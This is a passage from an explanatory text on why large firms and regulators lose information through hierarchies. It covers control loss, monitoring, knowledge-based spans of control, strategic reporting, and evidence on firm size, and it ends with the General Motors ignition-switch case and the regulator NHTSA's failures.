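Companies avoid most of these conversations by arranging people in a hierarchy, where each person deals mainly with one boss and a few subordinates. A manager's **span of control** is the number of people who report directly to her. If every manager has a span of five, a company with 15,625 front-line workers needs 3,906 managers on six levels. These 19,531 people could form about 191 million pairs, but the hierarchy has only 19,530 reporting lines, one for each person except the chief executive.

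In 2002, Google tried doing without most of this structure. *Organisational architecture and decision making* recounts that the company's founders removed the engineering managers because they wanted ideas to move faster and missed the atmosphere of graduate school. They gave up after a few months because too many people were taking their expense reports and personal quarrels straight to co-founder Larry Page.

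A hierarchy protects the person at the top from such questions, but most messages then pass through several people before they arrive. Each person can misunderstand the message, hold it back, or change it on purpose. Any of them can become an **information bottleneck**, which is a person, level or channel that can't process or pass on as much information as a decision needs.

### What remains of an order after six steps

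In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how stories and pictures change as they pass along a chain of people. In one case, eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. When people retold passages aloud, names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

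Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that the same thing happens to orders and reports inside a firm. He called the result **control loss**: the part of a superior's intention that nobody carries out because people distort or ignore it on the way down. If a subordinate carries out a share *a* of what her boss intends, and the same share survives at every step, then the share that reaches the front line after *k* steps is

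*A = a^k*.

The company with 15,625 workers has six steps between the chief executive and the front line. If 90% of each instruction survives each step, about 53% (0.9^6) reaches the front line. The workers then do as much of what the chief executive wants as about 8,300 workers would under perfect control. Each manager may think her own staff are doing well, because they carry out 90% of what she asks.

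Information is lost because executives have limited time, as well as because messages get distorted. Williamson, quoted in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), argues that a chief executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by giving up some of the detail she had about the old ones. Her instructions to each division also become less detailed. Williamson expected this even in a firm where everyone shares her aims, and expected it to be worse where they don't.

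### Why control loss could limit the size of a firm

Adding a level to the hierarchy still increases output in this model. With a span of five, the firm gets five times as many front-line workers, each 90% as useful as before, so it produces 4.5 times as much. But its wage bill grows fivefold, because in Williamson's formula the wage bill per front-line worker, including a share of all the managers' salaries, doesn't depend on the number of levels. The value of what each worker produces falls with every added level, and eventually it no longer covers the wage bill per worker.

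**Example: one level too many**

Suppose a worker who did exactly what the chief executive wanted would bring in €100,000 a year after the cost of materials. The wage bill comes to €60,000 per front-line worker, managers included. With a span of five and 90% of each instruction surviving each step, the firm's profit depends on its height as follows:

| Steps from top to front line | Front-line workers | Share of intentions carried out | Yearly profit or loss |
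|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | €0.15 million |
| 2 | 25 | 81% | €0.5 million |
| 3 | 125 | 73% | €1.6 million |
| 4 | 625 | 66% | €3.5 million |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | −€3.0 million |
| 6 | 15,625 | 53% | −€107 million |

The firm should stop at 625 workers. A fifth step would turn its profit into a loss, even though the new staff would be as capable as the old ones and sell their products at the same price.

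The most profitable size depends heavily on *a*. If 95% of each instruction survived each step instead of 90%, the most profitable firm in this example would have nine steps and nearly two million workers. The model can therefore explain why a firm stops growing at almost any size, but predicting a particular size requires a quite precise value of *a*.

A firm can also reduce the number of steps. If each manager in the company of 15,625 had 25 subordinates instead of five, there would be only three steps to the front line. At 90% per step, the company would get the equivalent of about 11,400 workers instead of 8,300. But each subordinate would get a fifth as much of the manager's time, so fewer instructions would probably survive each step. The flatter hierarchy does better only if more than 81% survive each step. As van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn explain, the better choice depends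 on whether a firm loses more because managers have too little time for each subordinate or because messages pass through too many people.

### The reply: staff who don't know when the boss is watching

Williamson's model takes *a* as given. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) instead treats it as the effort employees choose to make, which depends on how their managers supervise them.

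Suppose a warehouse supervisor has ten packers and can spend a tenth of her week watching each of them. If the packers know when she is coming, they can work hard only while she watches. If they can't tell when she is watching, and she docks enough pay from anyone she catches idling, they have a reason to work hard all week. Her boss can check on her in the same way, and so on up to the top, so an extra level of managers need not reduce the work done at the bottom.

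Calvo and Wellisz concluded that control loss may limit the size of a firm only if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them. Their analysis also gives a reason to pay a manager more than an equally able worker below her. If a supervisor of ten packers slacks, all ten can slack too, whereas a packer who slacks affects only her own work.

Economists have not settled the argument. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the reply, saying it needs "brave additional assumptions" and that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. On the other side, *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (Goubko and Mishin, 2008) describes a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian in which profit keeps rising with size even though managers also have to monitor their staff. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, firms can have a maximum size or none under reasonable values for the costs of management.

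Surprise checks address laziness, not misunderstanding. A packer who has heard that the fragile boxes go at the bottom will put them there all day, whether or not anyone is watching. A supervisor who sees the mistake can correct him only if the right instruction reached her.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They simulated an organisation in which the quality of communication between levels changes over time, and concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing changes outside it. By "uncontrollable" they mean that the boss no longer has enough information to find out what is wrong and fix it. They argue partly that a copy can never be more faithful than the original. That is true of a message that only travels along the chain, but a chief executive can also visit a shop and compare what she sees with what she ordered.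 Their conclusion comes from a computer model, not from a record of real companies losing control.

### Passing up only the hard problems

A chief executive doesn't need to know most of what happens in her company. If a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes, the shop assistant can handle it, and no one higher up needs to hear about it. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes a hierarchy as a way to save experts' time. Front-line workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who passes up whatever she can't solve.

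This arrangement saves more time than the reverse would. If managers learnt the common problems and workers learnt an equal number of rare ones, everyone would have as much to learn as before, but workers would have to ask for help far more often.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, show how this determines a manager's span of control. Let *z* be the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and *h* the manager's time per referred problem, measured in the time a worker takes to attempt one. With *n* workers, the manager receives *n × (1 − z)* problems and spends *h* on each. She has no time left when *h × n × (1 − z) = 1*, so the largest number of workers she can serve is

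*n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))*.

**Example: the claims department**

Suppose each claims handler in an insurance company gets one claim a day and can settle 90% of them without help. A supervisor needs half a day for each of the others. Then *z* is 0.9, *h* is 0.5, and the supervisor can look after 20 handlers, who together bring her two claims a day.

If she could explain each answer in a quarter of a day, she could look after 40 handlers. Anything that makes explaining quicker, whether a telephone or an AI assistant, increases the number she can look after. Training the handlers to settle 95% of claims themselves would also double that number.

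Now suppose the company has 2,000 handlers. They refer 200 claims a day, which keeps 100 supervisors busy. The supervisors settle most of these and refer the other 40 to 20 specialists. The specialists settle all but two, which go to the head of the department, who needs half a day for each. She is fully occupied, yet she sees only one claim in a thousand. If the company hired another 1,000 handlers with the same training, she would receive three claims a day and fall behind, however many supervisors and specialists it also hired. Somebody below her would have to learn to settle more of the hardest claims.

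Goubko and Mishin put the span of control in most real organisations at four to ten subordinates per manager. By Garicano's formula, each subordinate then takes up between a tenth and a quarter of the manager's time. Real managers also appraise their staff and sit in meetings, so referred problems cannot account for all of that time.

Data on French manufacturers from 2002 to 2007 give the theory indirect support. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that Caliendo and colleagues used job titles to divide each firm's staff into up to four layers, and treated wages as a measure of what people knew. Firms with one layer paid an average of €27.17 an hour. The bottom layer earned €18.15 in firms with two layers and €16.90 in firms with four, where the top layer earned €87.66. These averages compare very different firms, but when the same firm added a layer, average pay in its existing layers fell,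 and when it grew without adding one, their pay rose. This is what one would expect if people need to know less once they have somebody to ask. The data cover only hours and wages, though, so they don't prove that people were asking.

In the theory, two kinds of technology that people often lump together also have opposite effects. Better communication technology makes it easier to ask for help, so front-line staff can know less and the firm can have more levels of managers. When knowledge itself is easier to access, such as through a good database, staff can solve more problems themselves and some managers become unnecessary. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite a study of about 1,000 firms by Bloom and colleagues, who found that computer networks were associated with more decisions being made at head office, and planning and design software with more being made lower down. Bloom and colleagues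 did not claim that the technology caused either pattern.

Management by exception depends on workers at the bottom recognising the exceptions. In Garicano's model, workers always know when they can't solve a problem, but real workers can be confidently wrong. A handler who receives a claim for a kitchen fire caused by a toaster will probably find it routine and settle it. If ten handlers each settle one such claim, nobody above them learns that one model of toaster keeps catching fire. General Motors' staff made a similar mistake when they treated a faulty ignition switch as an inconvenience to drivers rather than a danger.

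### Why head office works with old news

Some information has to go to the top even when nobody has a problem. A retailer deciding how many coats to order for the winter needs sales figures from all its shops, and somebody has to combine them.

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), Radner models managers as processors that can handle only a limited amount of information at a time. He judges a hierarchy by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision after information arrives. Adding managers can shorten this delay but can't remove it, because some of the work has to be done in sequence.

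Suppose a company has 1,000 shops that each send in one report, and a manager can combine two reports into one in a day. One person working alone would need 999 days to produce a single report. With 500 people, the company can turn the 1,000 reports into 500 on the first day, then into 250, then 125, and so on, reaching a single report in ten days. Hiring more people won't make this faster, because each day can at best halve the number of reports. With a million shops, the process would take 20 days, even with half a million people working on the first day.

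Doubling the number of shops adds only one day to the delay. But the company must decide using figures that are at least ten days old, whereas the manager of a single shop can look at what she sold this morning. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, count this reliance on older information among the **diseconomies of scale**, the costs per unit of output that rise as an organisation grows. They weigh it against the advantages of spreading different risks and sharing information and costs across a large organisation.

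A company can avoid some of the delay by letting people at lower levels decide. The shop manager can order her own coats using this morning's figures, but she knows nothing about the other 999 shops. According to *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, this makes larger hierarchies possible, but only up to a limit. Beyond that, the information that reaches the top office is so old that processing it is worth less than the office costs to run. When conditions change faster, the best hierarchy is smaller, much as Coase expected, and should leave more decisions to its lower levels.

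Delay also affects how many subordinates each manager should have. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models a firm that minimises the combined cost of managers' wages and slow decisions. In the model, managers at the top should have fewer subordinates than those further down. If only speed matters, managers at every level should have the same number.

These results all come from models, and none gives the delay in an actual company. The models also assume that the people who compile the reports are trying to make them accurate.

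### Reports from people who want something

A factory manager who knows her factory can make 1,000 chairs a day might tell head office it can make 900, so that her target is easier to reach and she looks good when she beats it. McAfee and McMillan model this kind of advantage in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (1990). The manager knows more than the firm's owner about what the firm can do, and she can profit from the difference. The owner can recover some of this profit by paying her less than the full value of any extra output, but then she has less reason to produce it. So the firm operates inefficiently, to a degree that depends partly on the length of its managerial hierarchy.

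People who want different things may also be unable to tell each other the truth in any detail. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, the sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver makes the decision without being able to check the sender's message. Sending a message takes no money or effort.

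Suppose the ideal budget for a division, from head office's point of view, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Only the division's manager knows the value, and she always wants 5 more. Each side's loss rises with the square of the gap between the actual budget and the one it wants, so large errors are much worse than small ones.

An exact report cannot work. If head office believed her figures, the manager would add 5 to each of them. Head office would work this out and subtract 5, so she would add 10, and so on. She can, however, credibly say which of several broad bands the right budget falls in, because a lie would then give her a budget much too large instead of one slightly larger. With *b* as the size of the disagreement, measured as a share of the whole scale, the two can use *N* different messages only if

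*2 × b × N × (N − 1) < 1*.

Here *b* is 5/100, or 1/20, so at most three messages are possible. In effect, the manager can say "low" (0 to 13), "medium" (13 to 47) or "high" (47 to 100), and head office responds with a budget of about 7, 30 or 73 respectively. At the border between "low" and "medium", she would like a budget of about 18, which is equally far from 7 and 30, so she gains nothing by moving the border. The high band is by far the widest, because head office has most reason to doubt a request for a lot of money.

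The manager and head office differ by only 5 points, but head office typically misses the right budget by about 13. Without any report, it would miss by about 29. If they differed by 1 point, they could use seven messages. If they differed by 25 or more, head office would not believe anything the manager told it.

The problem is milder in most offices than in this example, where the manager can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. Head office can send an auditor, and a manager who exaggerates every year will soon lose her boss's trust. Head office can also try to reduce the disagreement itself, for instance by tying part of her bonus to the whole company's profits. But if the disagreement remains, a better reporting form won't help, because the manager already understands the question and doesn't want to answer it exactly.

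### What passes between levels in practice

In *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* (1978), the management researcher William Ouchi used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of controlling staff. Managers can watch how people work (behaviour control) or measure what they produce (output control).

Ouchi found almost no consistency in behaviour control between levels of the hierarchy. How closely a senior manager monitored her subordinates' work gave little indication of how closely they monitored their own staff. But output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss.

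This is a reason not to use a single value of *a* for everything a manager wants. Bartlett's participants lost numbers quickly because they had to remember them. A written sales target can pass through three levels unchanged, whereas an instruction like "Be patient with difficult customers" means something slightly different to everyone who repeats it.

Ouchi attributed the result for behaviour control to local conditions, so it isn't necessarily a sign of failure. A warehouse manager can see all her staff from her desk, while a manager of travelling sales staff may not see them for a week, so it would be odd if both supervised people the way their boss did. Ouchi's data cover which methods of control managers used, not how much of a particular order got through, so they don't provide a figure for Williamson's formula.

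Still, they help explain why large companies rely so heavily on targets and measurements. A chief executive with six levels below her cannot watch people work, and she cannot count on her managers to watch them as she would. Instead, she can set a target for each division and divide it into smaller targets for the levels below.

### What managers give up by steering on numbers

A false number, like the "4°C" in the chicken counter's logbook, passes up the hierarchy as easily as a true one. If head office ranks its shops by these readings, shop managers have a reason not to question them. A message is less likely to be garbled by careless repetition if it is expressed in numbers, but someone with a motive can still change them, and tying bonuses to the numbers can create that motive.

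Numbers also leave out the reasons behind them. Two shops might both report a 10% fall in sales, one because of roadworks outside and the other because customers have found a better product elsewhere. The first can wait for the roadworks to end, but the second needs something new to sell. Staff in each shop probably know the cause, but that knowledge is lost when somebody adds the two figures together.

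Most importantly, a company can measure only what somebody thought to measure. Suppose a firm that repairs boilers judges its engineers by how many repairs they finish in a day. One of them notices a crack in a part that should last twenty years. He could replace the part in half an hour and move on, or spend the afternoon finding out whether other boilers have the same crack. Investigating would lower his count for the day, and his form has no box for cracks that might matter later. The firm could add boxes for these cracks, repeat visits and customers' complaints, but somebody at head office would need time to read them.

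## If size is such a handicap, why are the largest firms so successful?

Many of the largest companies are thriving, though they should lose out to smaller rivals if people become harder to hire, direct and inform as a company grows. Walmart's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) puts the American retailer's workforce at about 2.1 million people, who serve around 280 million customers a week. Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual filing for investors, reports about 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025.

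In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, the management consultant Canbäck (2002) asked the opposite question: why did the biggest businesses have a few hundred thousand employees instead of ten or a hundred million? He noted that no US company employed more than a million people. Walmart came closest, with 910,000 in 1998. It now employs about 1.6 million in the United States alone (Walmart, *Our People*), so a million employees was never a fixed limit. Canbäck's study is still a rare attempt to measure the disadvantages of size.

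### Testing the theory on 784 manufacturers

Canbäck collected data on 784 US manufacturers with sales of more than $500 million. From Williamson's later work he took four ways in which size might harm a firm. None of them is easy to observe, so he chose a stand-in for each, which Canbäck (2004) lists in a summary published under the same title:

- Employees feel less committed because they cannot see what their small part contributes. The stand-in is the average labour cost per employee.
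- Senior managers lose touch with their staff and shareholders. The stand-ins are the age of the company and how long its top managers have worked there.
- Large firms reward seniority more than merit. The stand-in is spending on research and development as a share of sales.
- Messages become distorted on their way through the hierarchy. The stand-in is the number of levels.

High pay could be a sign of low commitment if people want higher pay to work in a large organisation, as Coase suggested. High research spending could be a sign of poor incentives if badly rewarded researchers produce less for the same money.

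Canbäck also included three things that might offset the harm: economies of scale, good organisation, and a narrow range of products and markets. His main model gave these estimates:

| Factor | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
|---|---|---|
| Low commitment | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Managers out of touch | −0.61* | −0.46 |
| Weak incentives | −0.06 | −0.37* |
| Distorted messages | +0.09 | −0.16 |
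| Economies of scale | none assumed | +0.48* |
| Good organisation | +0.21 | +0.50 |
| Narrow range of activities | +0.15 | +0.36 |

The numbers are in standard deviations. For example, firms whose managers were one standard deviation more out of touch grew 0.61 standard deviations more slowly, other things being equal. Asterisks mark the three estimates that would be unlikely if the factor had no effect. Together, the factors accounted for 44% of the differences in growth and 34% of the differences in profitability.

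In the table, the estimated harm from bureaucracy is at least as large for profits as for growth, though less certain. But the offsetting factors help profits much more than growth, so a large firm can stay profitable while it grows slowly. This differs slightly from Canbäck's conclusion that bureaucracy harms growth more than profits.

Canbäck's study neither supports nor refutes the part of Williamson's theory of control loss that concerns distorted messages. Firms with more levels did grow more slowly, but the number of levels alone accounted for only 2% of the differences in growth. Once Canbäck added the other factors, he could no longer tell whether extra levels did any harm. The number of levels is a crude measure of distortion, because two firms with seven levels each may lose very different amounts of information.

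Even the clearest results have other possible explanations. A company that has grown fast will have hired many of its managers recently, so rapid growth may cause short careers at the company rather than result from them. Young companies are often in young industries, where all firms grow faster, and Canbäck could not find suitable data to adjust for industry. He knew the managers' length of service at only 163 of the 784 firms. Accountants normally deduct research spending from profits immediately, so a firm that spends heavily on research will look less profitable for a while even if its researchers have excellent incentives. Canbäck calls most of his hypotheses "confirmed", but adds in a note that "not rejected" would be more accurate.

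### Why the best firms hide the cost of size

Comparing large firms with small ones can give the wrong answer about whether size helps, even with perfect data, because efficient firms attract customers and grow while inefficient ones stay small or close. Economists call this **selection**. Because of it, large firms can outperform small ones even if growing made each of them less efficient.

**Example: three bakery companies**

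Suppose three bakery companies differ in the quality of their recipes and managers. If size cost nothing, they would make a yearly profit of €10,000, €20,000 and €40,000 per employee. But every additional thousand employees lowers a company's profit per employee by €1,000, because of slower decisions and lost information. Let *q* be the company's profit per employee without the cost of size, in thousands of euros, and *n* its number of employees, in thousands. Its total profit in millions of euros is

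*P = n × (q − n)*,

which is highest when *n* is half of *q*. If each company chooses its most profitable size, the result is:

| Profit per employee if size cost nothing | Employees | Actual profit per employee | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 5,000 | €5,000 | €25 million |
| €20,000 | 10,000 | €10,000 | €100 million |
| €40,000 | 20,000 | €20,000 | €400 million |

Across the three companies, profit per employee rises by €1,000 with every thousand employees. But growth itself has the opposite effect, with each additional thousand employees lowering a company's profit per employee by €1,000. If the best company had stopped at 5,000 employees, it would be making €35,000 from each of them instead of €20,000. But its total profit would be only €175 million, so its owners are right to prefer the larger and clumsier company.

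Canbäck ran into a similar problem with old companies. At first, he estimated that out-of-touch managers made a firm more profitable (+0.26). This may be because unprofitable companies rarely grow old, so the old companies in his data were the successful ones. When he allowed a company's age to have its own effect on profits, the estimate changed to −0.33, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

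A merger makes a company larger without making it better. If two companies like the weakest bakery merged and kept all their staff, the new company would have 10,000 employees and no profit. It would have to save €5,000 per employee to earn what the two had earned separately. Canbäck was sceptical of mergers for much the same reason. He expected the costs of size to cancel most of the savings, although his study did not follow firms before and after they merged.

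A better test would need firms that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to their quality. Le Barbanchon and colleagues did something similar when they separated the effect of hiring difficulties from a firm's success.

### Superstar firms

Selection can become stronger over time. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2023) used US census data on individual firms since 1982 to study what happens when globalisation or new technology moves sales towards each industry's most productive firms, which they call **superstar firms**. A shopper who once bought from the better of two local shops can now order from the best retailer in the country, so a small advantage can win many more customers than before.

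Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017), in *Concentrating on the Fall of the Labor Share*, found that across much of the private sector, a few firms in each industry had come to account for more of its sales. Canbäck (1997), in *Limits of Firm Size*, thought that large firms were not becoming more dominant, but he was writing only about manufacturing and cited earlier data. His measure of concentration in US industry rose only from 35% in 1947 to 37% in 1982, the year when the census data of Autor and colleagues begin.

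Sales can also rise while staff numbers fall. Canbäck reports that large US manufacturers employed 16 million people in 1979 and 11 million in 1994. Superstar firms have a low labour share, meaning that wages make up a small part of the value they produce, so they can take over much of an industry's sales without employing a matching share of its workers. Canbäck suspected that the number of people a firm can manage effectively is what limits its size. The bottlenecks described so far also arise mostly from the number of people in a company, so a software company that doubles its sales without hiring anyone avoids most of them.

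A firm can have a low labour share and still pay high wages. A firm that produces €500,000 of value per employee and pays each of them €100,000 has a labour share of 20%. A rival that produces €80,000 per employee and pays €60,000 has a labour share of 75%, although its staff earn less.

Large employers tend to pay more. Canbäck cites a wage gap that a 1990 book, *Employers Large and Small*, could not explain. He treats the gap as a cost of bureaucracy, but large firms may also hire more skilled people or share some of their profits with them. The gap can be small between similar workers. At the rate Bloesch and colleagues estimated for Denmark, a firm with 100,000 employees would pay at most about 10% more than a firm with 100.

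### How large firms contain the problem

Many large firms split themselves into divisions that keep their own accounts. In the **multidivisional form**, as Williamson described it, each division makes its own operating decisions, while head office audits the divisions and concentrates on strategy. Amazon has three such parts: North America, International, and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. Amazon Web Services has its own chief executive, who does not need to know about supply shortages in the warehouses. Walmart likewise reports separate results for its US stores, its international business and its Sam's Club warehouse stores.

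Head office can judge a division by its profits without following everything it does. This works best when the divisions have little to do with each other. If an engine division sells to a car division, somebody has to set the price of an engine, and a higher price makes the engine division look better and the car division look worse. Their managers then have a reason to argue about the price instead of improving the car. Williamson expected prices inside large firms to become unrealistic for reasons like this.

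Canbäck's estimates for "good organisation" combine divisional structure with ratings of corporate governance, such as how well the board is set up to supervise the managers. He found that firms scoring higher were more profitable, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from governance. Canbäck thought firms had already gained what they could from divisions more than 25 years earlier. The governance ratings are open to doubt because they came partly from *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired companies, and people may admire a board because the company makes money.

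Standard procedures reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Walmart has 4,611 stores in its main US business. If head office finds a better way to stock a freezer, it can send the same instructions to all of them, so store managers don't each have to work it out. Its policy of steady low prices instead of frequent promotions probably also spares managers many decisions about what to discount and when. This may be one reason a retailer could grow past a million employees. Coase expected organising costs to rise faster when a firm's activities differ in kind, and one Walmart store is much like another. But Williamson expected large firms to employ too many people just to check that others were following procedures.

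A company can also leave work to people outside its hierarchy. In 1997, Canbäck estimated that Toyota employed about 110,000 people directly and that about a million worked within its sphere of influence, which includes suppliers and their suppliers. Amazon uses independent contractors and temporary staff, and lets other businesses sell through its website for a fee. If one of these sellers orders too many umbrellas, no Amazon manager has to deal with the extra stock. Outsourcing brings back the transaction costs that Coase described, so it is not always worthwhile.

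Software passes on some of the information that managers would otherwise have to relay. Amazon's shops can list hundreds of millions of products, far more than a hierarchy of buyers could review. Bloom and colleagues linked some kinds of software to more decisions being made at lower levels, so software does not always strengthen head office.

### When the advantages of size are worth the delay

None of these methods eliminates the inefficiencies of size, but economies of scale often outweigh them. The cost per unit falls as a company makes more of a product. Suppose an airliner costs €10 billion to design. The design costs €100 million per aircraft if the manufacturer sells 100, but €10 million if it sells 1,000. The larger manufacturer could waste €50 million per aircraft on meetings, duplicated work and outdated plans and still have lower costs than a perfectly organised small one.

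Market power can raise a large firm's profits even when its size saves nothing in production. Amazon warns its investors that rivals with greater resources may get better terms from suppliers, price more aggressively, or lock in customers with restrictive terms. A large firm can use any of these tactics against a smaller one, and it may also influence the rules that both must follow. High profits therefore do not show that a firm is well run, since they may come from excellent products or from customers who have nowhere else to go.

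Suppose a start-up develops a better kettle in three months, while a large manufacturer needs two years and the approval of several committees to produce a worse one. The manufacturer already has a factory, a well-known name and space on the shelves of 10,000 shops. It may therefore outsell the start-up in its first week of sales, or buy the start-up before its own kettle is approved.

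## Why can't regulators see what is happening inside a large corporation?

A regulator gets most of its information about a large company from the company itself. Some information is lost between the factory floor and head office, and the company may gain by withholding what remains from the regulator. A chief executive who doubts a report can demand the files or dismiss the person who wrote it, but a regulator usually has to ask, and its few staff have to check the answers of many companies.

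### Paying for a secret

Suppose a government wants factories to pollute less and offers to cover their costs. Cutting a tonne of pollution costs some factories €20 and others €60, depending on their equipment, and only a factory's managers know its cost. If the government pays whatever cost a factory reports, a factory that spends €20 will report €60 and keep the extra €40. Economists call this gain an **information rent**, because the factory earns it only by knowing something the government doesn't.

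The government could refuse to pay more than €20 a tonne. That removes the rent, but the factories with a cost of €60 will then do nothing. Suppose half the factories are of each kind, each could cut one tonne, and the public gains €80 from every tonne. The two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Public's average gain after paying | Factory's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €60 a tonne | €20 | €20 | €40 |
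| Pay €20 a tonne | €30 | €0 | €30 |

The stingy rule is better for taxpayers but less efficient, because half the factories don't make a cut that would cost €60 and be worth €80.

Baron and Myerson worked out the best compromise for a monopolist in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982). In terms of the factories, the government offers two contracts. A factory that reports a low cost has to cut 100 tonnes. A factory that reports a high cost has to cut only *q* tonnes, at €60 each. A low-cost factory that lied would make €40 on each of those *q* tonnes, so the government has to offer it at least as much for telling the truth. Its rent is

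*R = (60 − 20) × q*.

Lowering *q* from 100 to 25 cuts the rent each low-cost factory receives from €4,000 to €1,000, but the government gives up 75 tonnes of cuts at every high-cost factory. To learn the factories' true costs, the government must either pay higher rents or accept more pollution.

Even a government that can read a firm's accounts can't tell whether its costs are high because of old equipment or because its managers made little effort to save, a problem Laffont and Tirole analysed in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). If the government refunds all the firm's costs, the firm makes no excess profit but has no reason to economise. A fixed payment encourages the firm to economise by letting it keep whatever it saves, but a firm with naturally low costs then keeps a large profit. Laffont and Tirole's solution is again to offer a choice of contracts, in which the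 most efficient firms pick the fixed payment.

Most environmental rules don't pay factories to comply, so the rent can instead be a looser limit or a later deadline. A firm wins these by convincing the regulator that compliance would be ruinously expensive.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

In these models, the firm knows its own costs, but a large corporation may have all the information needed to answer a question without anyone in it having put that information together. General Motors (GM) started selling cars with a dangerous ignition switch in 2002 and did not recall them until 2014.

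The switch turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "Run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes. It also shut off the unit that fires the airbags, so the airbags could fail if the car then crashed.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) comes with a statement of facts that GM accepted as true. GM's specification required the ignition switch to have a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres. Early versions repeatedly fell short in tests, but the engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and let production go ahead. From 2004, customers, journalists and GM employees reported engines cutting out. GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries that November and closed it four months later without taking action. It rejected several fixes, including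 a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

The engineers thought they were deciding whether to spend a dollar to fix an annoyance. GM later hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. He told a US Senate committee that the engineers who investigated the car in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key slipped (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). Other GM employees had known since at least 2001 that an airbag unit without power would not work.

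In April 2006, the switch engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice. As a result, nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. Cars already on the road still had the old switch.

Over the following years, different people at GM each held a part of the explanation:

| Who | What they knew | What they were missing |
|---|---|---|
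| Engineers reviewing complaints, 2004–2005 | The key could slip and stall the car | The airbags would then fail |
| An airbag engineer tracking crashes from 2007 | Many of the crashed cars had recorded their power as off or nearly off | Why the power was off |
| Lawyers handling claims, by 2011 | Several deaths and injuries involved an "anomaly" in the ignition | The switch took too little force to turn |
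| Investigators at a salvage yard, 2012 | Switches in older cars turned too easily, but those in newer cars didn't | An engineer had changed the part in 2006 |

The investigators asked the switch engineer whether he had changed anything that would explain the difference, and he said no. A March 2007 note in the file of an unrelated GM inquiry recorded the change. GM's investigators learned of it only in 2013, after a lawyer suing GM over a woman's death confronted the engineer with X-rays of the two switches.

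People outside GM had worked out much of the cause years earlier. In February 2007, a Wisconsin police officer who had examined a crashed car reported that the position of the ignition switch seemed to have disabled the car's airbags. Two months later, an Indiana University study of the same crash reached the same conclusion and cited a bulletin about the switch that GM had sent to its own dealers. In July 2012, one of GM's lawyers forwarded the study to the manager of the company's safety investigations.

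GM had a committee for bringing such facts together. According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), it included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that somebody would notice when a problem in one part affected another. *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), published by NAFUSA, an association of former US prosecutors, quotes his finding that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" but that it was very hard to identify anyone who had made a decision.

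### How a bottleneck inside the company blinds the regulator

US law required GM to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a defect within five working days of determining that it affected safety. At GM, three vice presidents made that determination, after a case had passed through several other meetings. No employee had the authority to report a safety defect to NHTSA until they had made it. If the facts never reached the vice presidents, the five days never started. The information bottleneck that slowed GM's own engineers therefore also kept NHTSA from learning about defects.

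The arrangement also suited people with something to hide. By the spring of 2012, GM's investigators knew that the switch could disable the airbags. They kept the case out of the recall process for another year and a half because GM wanted a remedy and a full explanation ready before it told anyone. A failure to assemble what it knew can't explain GM's silence during that period.

A regulator who reviews a company's procedures learns little about the cases that staff keep out of them. NHTSA, for example, was looking at GM's procedures for handling defects. In October 2012, GM's safety director and colleagues assured the agency that the company handled defects promptly and methodically. The following July, the agency's head of defect investigations complained that GM was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act". In a November 2013 presentation, GM responded with a graph showing that in 2012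 it took an average of 13 days to decide on a recall once a case entered the formal process. GM did not mention the faulty ignition switch, which had entered that process two days before the presentation, after about 804 days of investigation.

The agency also missed the defect partly through its own failings. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* describes a government audit that found NHTSA had information linking the switch to fatal accidents as early as 2007. According to Morgan (2015), in *Government investigators blast NHTSA in new safety report*, the agency stopped monitoring the problem in 2008 when the person in charge of it left. IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* (2015) reports that NHTSA admitted it had not challenged GM's incomplete answers or understood important technology in the cars. Without knowing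 how the airbags got their power, NHTSA could not ask GM the right questions about them.

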